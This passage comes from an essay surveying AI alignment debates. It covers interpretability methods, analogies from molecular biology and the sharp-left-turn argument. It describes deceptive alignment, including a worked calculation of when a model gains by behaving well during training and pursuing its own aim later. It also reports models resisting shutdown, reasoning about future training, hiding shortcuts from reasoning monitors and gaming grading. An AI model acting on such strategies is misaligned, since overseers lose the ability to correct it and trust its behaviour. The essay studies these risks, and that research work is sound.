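Steinhardt soon worked on this himself. In December 2022, he and Burns, Ye and Klein published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, an attempt to read a model's beliefs without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a small probe on the model's internal activity to give them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The probe minimized

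(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the solution of assigning everything a probability of 50%. On average, the probe's answers were somewhat more accurate than the model's own.

But in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary other features can meet these requirements as well as truth does. When they added irrelevant words to the questions, the probe could end up tracking those words instead of the truth. Consistency provided only some of the bits needed to identify the truth.

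Researchers have had more success in finding readable parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, challenge the common belief that individual neurons are too muddled to interpret. They looked for small groups of neurons that make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B choose "is" or "are" correctly. Let *m* be the model's preference for the correct form. They measured how faithful a group *C* is to the full model *M* as

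(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(*C*) is the preference when every neuron outside the group is held at its average value, and *m*(∅) is the preference when all neurons are. A score of 1 means that the group does the whole job. About 200 neurons came close to it.

They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. But the "state" group had no such effect. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person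 to interpret easily.

In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap made a broader case for using neurons to interpret models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that individual facts are spread over many neurons, though mostly ones that represent related concepts.

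It is less clear how well this will scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each model has to keep active per token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Readable neurons are less useful in the larger model if one has to read that many more of them.

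Researchers can also read too much into a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that many interpretability methods, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

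Even a correct account of a model's parts may leave out what Steinhardt needs to know. The Dallas circuit explains how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not whether the model answers truthfully because people want it to or because raters reward it.

The toxic persona feature comes closer to what Steinhardt hoped for, because it provided information that a test of the model's outputs had missed. Wang and colleagues mixed different amounts of bad data into otherwise correct training sets. At 5%, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and scored 0% on the same test. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and had used it to select the feature. They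 describe this as a relatively easy audit, and say that they don't know how well the full method would work for unforeseen problems.

Newer tools rely less on knowing the answer in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that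 neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on uses like these. For years it mainly tried to break networks down into understandable components and work out how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can therefore learn less from what the models write, which makes Steinhardt's argument for looking inside them more pressing.

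## Can findings carry over to systems far more capable than those studied?

In 2022, machine learning was too young to show whether findings carry over to far more capable systems, so Steinhardt drew largely on biology to argue that they do.

### From viruses to people

The phage group was a loose network of biologists that formed in the 1940s around Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria. They studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because these were the simplest system they could find. Most biologists at the time worked on more complex organisms, and the group was betting that its results would apply to those too.

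In 1943, Luria and Delbrück asked why a few bacteria survive an attack by a virus. Contact with the virus might make some cells resistant, or some cells might have mutated beforehand. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If contact caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts would roughly equal their mean. But a cell that mutated early in a culture's growth would leave many resistant descendants, so a few cultures would have far more survivors than the rest. They found this second pattern. According to the encyclopedia article *Phage group*, the experiment showed that bacteria have genes, as other organisms do, and that these can mutate spontaneously.

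In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive atoms to label the DNA of one batch of phages and the protein of another. When the phages infected bacteria, most of the DNA entered the cells and most of the protein stayed outside. This was key evidence that phage genes are made of DNA, as human genes are.

Steinhardt's own example is the group's discovery of restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Human cells don't defend themselves this way, but the chemistry carried over to humans. The enzymes also cut human DNA, because it is the same molecule, and they became the foundation of genetic engineering.

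Jacques Monod later worked out how the gut bacterium *E. coli* controls the lac operon, a group of genes it needs to digest lactose. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and stops the cell from reading these genes. When lactose is present, a molecule derived from it makes the repressor release the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes that digest lactose. Monod is often quoted as saying that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. Human cells also use proteins to switch genes on and off, though the details differ.

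Bacteria gave biologists little reason to expect gene splicing. Most human genes contain stretches that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out before it makes a protein. By joining the remaining pieces in different ways, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. Biologists discovered splicing in 1977 in an adenovirus, which infects human cells and relies on their splicing machinery. So a simple system was enough to reveal splicing, but it had to be one that used that machinery.

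A critic could attribute the phage group's success to common descent. Harvard's *Eddy Lab Finds New Exceptions to the (Almost) Universal Code of Life* explains that humans and *E. coli* descend from an ancestor that lived billions of years ago, and that almost all life still uses the same genetic code. Neural networks have no such ancestor. Steinhardt has some sympathy for this objection but replies that it makes the phage group's bet look more obvious than it was. He adds that shared ancestry doesn't guarantee shared traits, since some bacteria and viruses have circular genomes and humans have linear ones.

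This reply explains why the success was surprising at the time, but it does not identify anything in machine learning that would play the role of ancestry. The best candidate is probably that developers train new networks much as they trained the old ones, by gradient descent and largely on human text. That would be a reason to expect findings to carry over to the next few generations of models, but a weaker reason to expect them to carry over to a system built very differently.

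A commenter on the post objected that the phage group already knew a lot about the complex organisms it hoped to explain. The commenter imagines aliens who have never seen a human and study *E. coli* to learn about Earth's intelligent beings. They might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and find their way mainly by sensing chemicals.

Unlike the aliens, machine-learning researchers can check a finding on each new generation of models and drop it when it fails, as they did with the assumption that poisoning a model takes a fixed percentage of its training data. But they can't check in advance whether a finding will hold for the generation that matters most.

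Controlled experiments don't fully remove this difficulty. Steinhardt uses them to explain why findings generalize better in biology than in economics, and they can show which of two causes is at work in the systems studied. But economists also face a problem that experiments may not solve. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when a government acts on what economists have learned about them, so the old regularities can break down. Unlike bacteria, a sufficiently capable AI might do the same when researchers act on what they have learned about it.

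### A model that behaves well to avoid being changed

In January 2022, Steinhardt worked through a thought experiment about deceptive alignment. It assumes that a model is a perfect optimizer with an aim of its own, which he admits is unrealistic. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Developers score each of the model's actions and adjust its parameters to raise future scores.
2. The model's own aim differs from what the developers reward, and it values later results almost as much as immediate ones.
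3. If it pursues its own aim during training, it scores badly, and the adjustments make it less likely to act that way again.
4. If it always takes the action with the highest score, training has nothing to correct, and its aim survives.
5. Once training is over, it can pursue that aim without any risk that the developers' adjustments will change it.

Whether a model gains from deception depends largely on how far-sighted it is. Suppose it gains 1 unit from each step on which it pursues its own aim, and discounts future gains by a factor of *γ* per step. If it acts at once, it gets 10 such steps before training changes it, worth (1 − *γ*^10)/(1 − *γ*) in total. If it waits through 1,000 steps of training and then acts freely forever, it gets *γ*^1000/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99, acting at once is worth about 9.6 and waiting only 0.004, so deception leaves it worse off. With *γ* = 0.9999, acting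 at once is worth about 10 and waiting about 9,000.

Steinhardt at first found the scenario crazy, because machine-learning systems didn't seem to work like that. He came to discount this intuition because it relied on models being bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training, and both abilities could emerge with scale. But he still had some doubts. A model that really wants what its developers want would score just as well, so the outcome depends on which kind of model training tends to produce. A network may also learn what its developers reward long before it can plan far ahead. He ended up expecting something like the scenario but different in many details, with networks that have "drives", comparable to human hunger or curiosity, instead of an explicit goal.

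The February post answers the objection that a deceptive AI much smarter than humans might change its internal representations to defeat interpretability tools, and might spoil other measurements too. Steinhardt agrees that nobody could rely on measurements of such an AI, but he thinks people would already be in hopeless trouble by then. He sees the main task as steering training well away from producing one.

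That is a sensible goal, but it requires developers to notice a model drifting toward deception while they can still trust their measurements. Steinhardt's example of the first nuclear reactor shows what this takes. Enrico Fermi's team piled up 57 layers of uranium. Nothing would have happened with 56, but 57 left unsupervised would have killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew from theory and careful monitoring where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods that could slow the reaction. Steinhardt concedes that AI researchers have no equivalent of the rods or the monitoring, though he thinks they can develop them.

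A model will probably try to deceive people before it is good at it, so there may be a period of clumsy, visible attempts. After that, clean test results are hard to interpret, because developers can't tell from them alone how many deceptive models the tests miss. Suppose 10% of models at some stage are deceptive. If the tests catch 90% of those, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If they catch only 20%, the chance is about 8%, barely below the original 10%.

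Some measurements are already less reliable than they look. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. Measurements of internal activity, such as those in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, may stay useful for longer.

### The sharp left turn

Four months after Steinhardt's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that good results on earlier systems would offer little comfort. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

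His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread our ancestors' genes, and it produced creatures that enjoyed food and sex. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares thinks abilities generalize better than goals because many different tasks require the same skills of thinking accurately and getting things done, so training pushes a system toward general competence. What the system uses that competence for is a "free parameter", and nothing pushes it toward human preferences with similar strength. A competent system also has reasons to resist the limits its developers have trained into it, since it can achieve more of almost any goal if nobody shuts it down.

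Nate Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI to follow instructions in many games, to accept being shut down and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes far more capable and starts trying to avoid shutdown.

Steinhardt would presumably reply that "do what people want" is one of a few natural generalizations, so a little information could fix the free parameter. Soares doubts that training would fix it at the right value, and he doesn't count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence that it has. He admits that sceptics of his view may stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify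 those levels in advance.

### Before and After

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that methods people can test only before an AI could overpower humanity have to work the first time they are used after that point. People can survive earlier mistakes and learn from them, but a single later mistake could kill everyone. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. One commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that gradual progress between the two periods does not remove the need to generalize from one to the other.

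Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) had already given two analogies for how findings can fail to carry over. In the first, people test whether Bob would be a good dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. The second is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for everything people could test but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only signs of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

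The physics example directly challenges Steinhardt, because Newton's laws are about as good as empirical findings get. But as Soares notes, the laws are accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit. Whether findings carry over therefore depends largely on how much the first dangerous AI differs from the last one that people could safely test.

Some critics expect the difference to be small. In the discussion of a later post, one argued that each aligned model could help align a slightly more capable successor, so no single step would be very risky. But even a modest step can introduce a new kind of problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes. Earlier steam engines pumped water and didn't need them. Cugnot allegedly crashed into a wall. A commenter replied that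 new problems may be possible at every step without being likely. That is fair, but even a small chance of a fatal problem could still be too high.

### Was evolution a special case?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the analogy to evolution behind Soares's prediction. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only the slow changes in their genes remain. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

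Quintin Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture passed on what people learned in their lifetimes, a resource evolution had left unused. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training large models directly, so he sees no comparable resource that AI could suddenly start using.

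Steinhardt still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but people can run experiments on both processes now. He also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capabilities, and expects none of the techniques to fail catastrophically when combined with any of the advances. This is encouraging for ordinary progress, though all eleven advances came from people who could inspect the results and try again.

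*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would exclude most arguments from past cases, because the exact mechanism rarely carries over. The standard would also count against Steinhardt's example of the phage group. Pope's account is still a good reason to rely less on human evolution to forecast how suddenly AI will improve. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about Before and After, which doesn't depend on evolution or a sudden leap.

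*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI will be and how closely people will supervise it. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Hubinger's middle position

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is more positive about current models than Soares is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most of them pretty well aligned and thinks one of his earlier worries has mostly not come true. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. He and his co-authors had argued in 2023 that training a model only to predict text should yield a predictor, not an agent with goals, and this stayed true through substantial scaling,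 which is a good example of the generalization Steinhardt described.

Hubinger thinks the hardest problems haven't arrived yet. People can still check most of what models do. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions or misbehaved openly in staged scenarios.

Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on tasks that take a long time in the real world, such as running a company. Training on these tasks rewards gaining resources and influence, and favours systems that plan far ahead. In terms of Steinhardt's thought experiment, it could push *γ* toward 1. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this source at 20–25%. He also worries about relying on each model to help align the next, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research and pass its own goals to its successor.

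Hubinger and Steinhardt largely agree. Both think researchers should work on deception before it becomes effective, and both want interpretability to provide information that behaviour doesn't. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why looking inside a model must get harder with scale. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test.

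### Early signs in current models

One ingredient of deceptive alignment has now appeared without anyone trying to produce it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect later training. In some cases it considered that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely in future models. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing routine tests of the model for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The test scenarios did not mention training or future models.

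A model needs this kind of reasoning to carry out step 4 of Steinhardt's thought experiment. But a model can reason this way without bad aims, and GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. The reasoning was also easy to see because the model wrote it down. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to think at length about how to earn reward. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. Steinhardt's plan to steer training would also require this.

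Developers could easily lose this source of information. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated how much the problem had shrunk.

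This was a single accident, and it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training may have made it less likely to write certain sentences, but the effect is much the same for someone monitoring the model. The result also bears on Steinhardt's idea, drawn from his thought experiment, that developers might use interpretability to supervise a network's internal representations. Training a model to look good on a measurement may make that measurement less reliable. Internal activity might be harder to distort than written reasoning, but the Google result doesn't test that.

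Dragan and Popa give this case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

### Which research is worth doing now?

Steinhardt's thought experiment left him more interested in which drives networks develop and how they arise. He also wanted people to look harder for cases in which larger models behave worse on unfamiliar inputs, since the evidence at the time suggested the opposite. Finally, he proposed measuring how much more easily networks fool people given 5 seconds to think than people given 2 minutes or 30.

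Hubinger wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test ways of detecting and correcting misalignment. He would now use them to study long-horizon reinforcement learning before the dangerous version arises on its own. Biologists found splicing in a similar way, by studying a simple virus that used the relevant machinery. He also recommends research on predicting how a given kind of training will generalize, on overseeing work too complex for people to check, and on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. Pope favours experiments on AI systems that contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data.

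Soares values some of the same work. He describes interpretability as an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds, and in a follow-up to his 2022 essay he discusses proposals he thinks have some promise. But he expects that understanding AI better will make it more powerful before making it safe. He would therefore prefer to stop AI development entirely and seek a good future by other routes, such as uploading human minds to computers.
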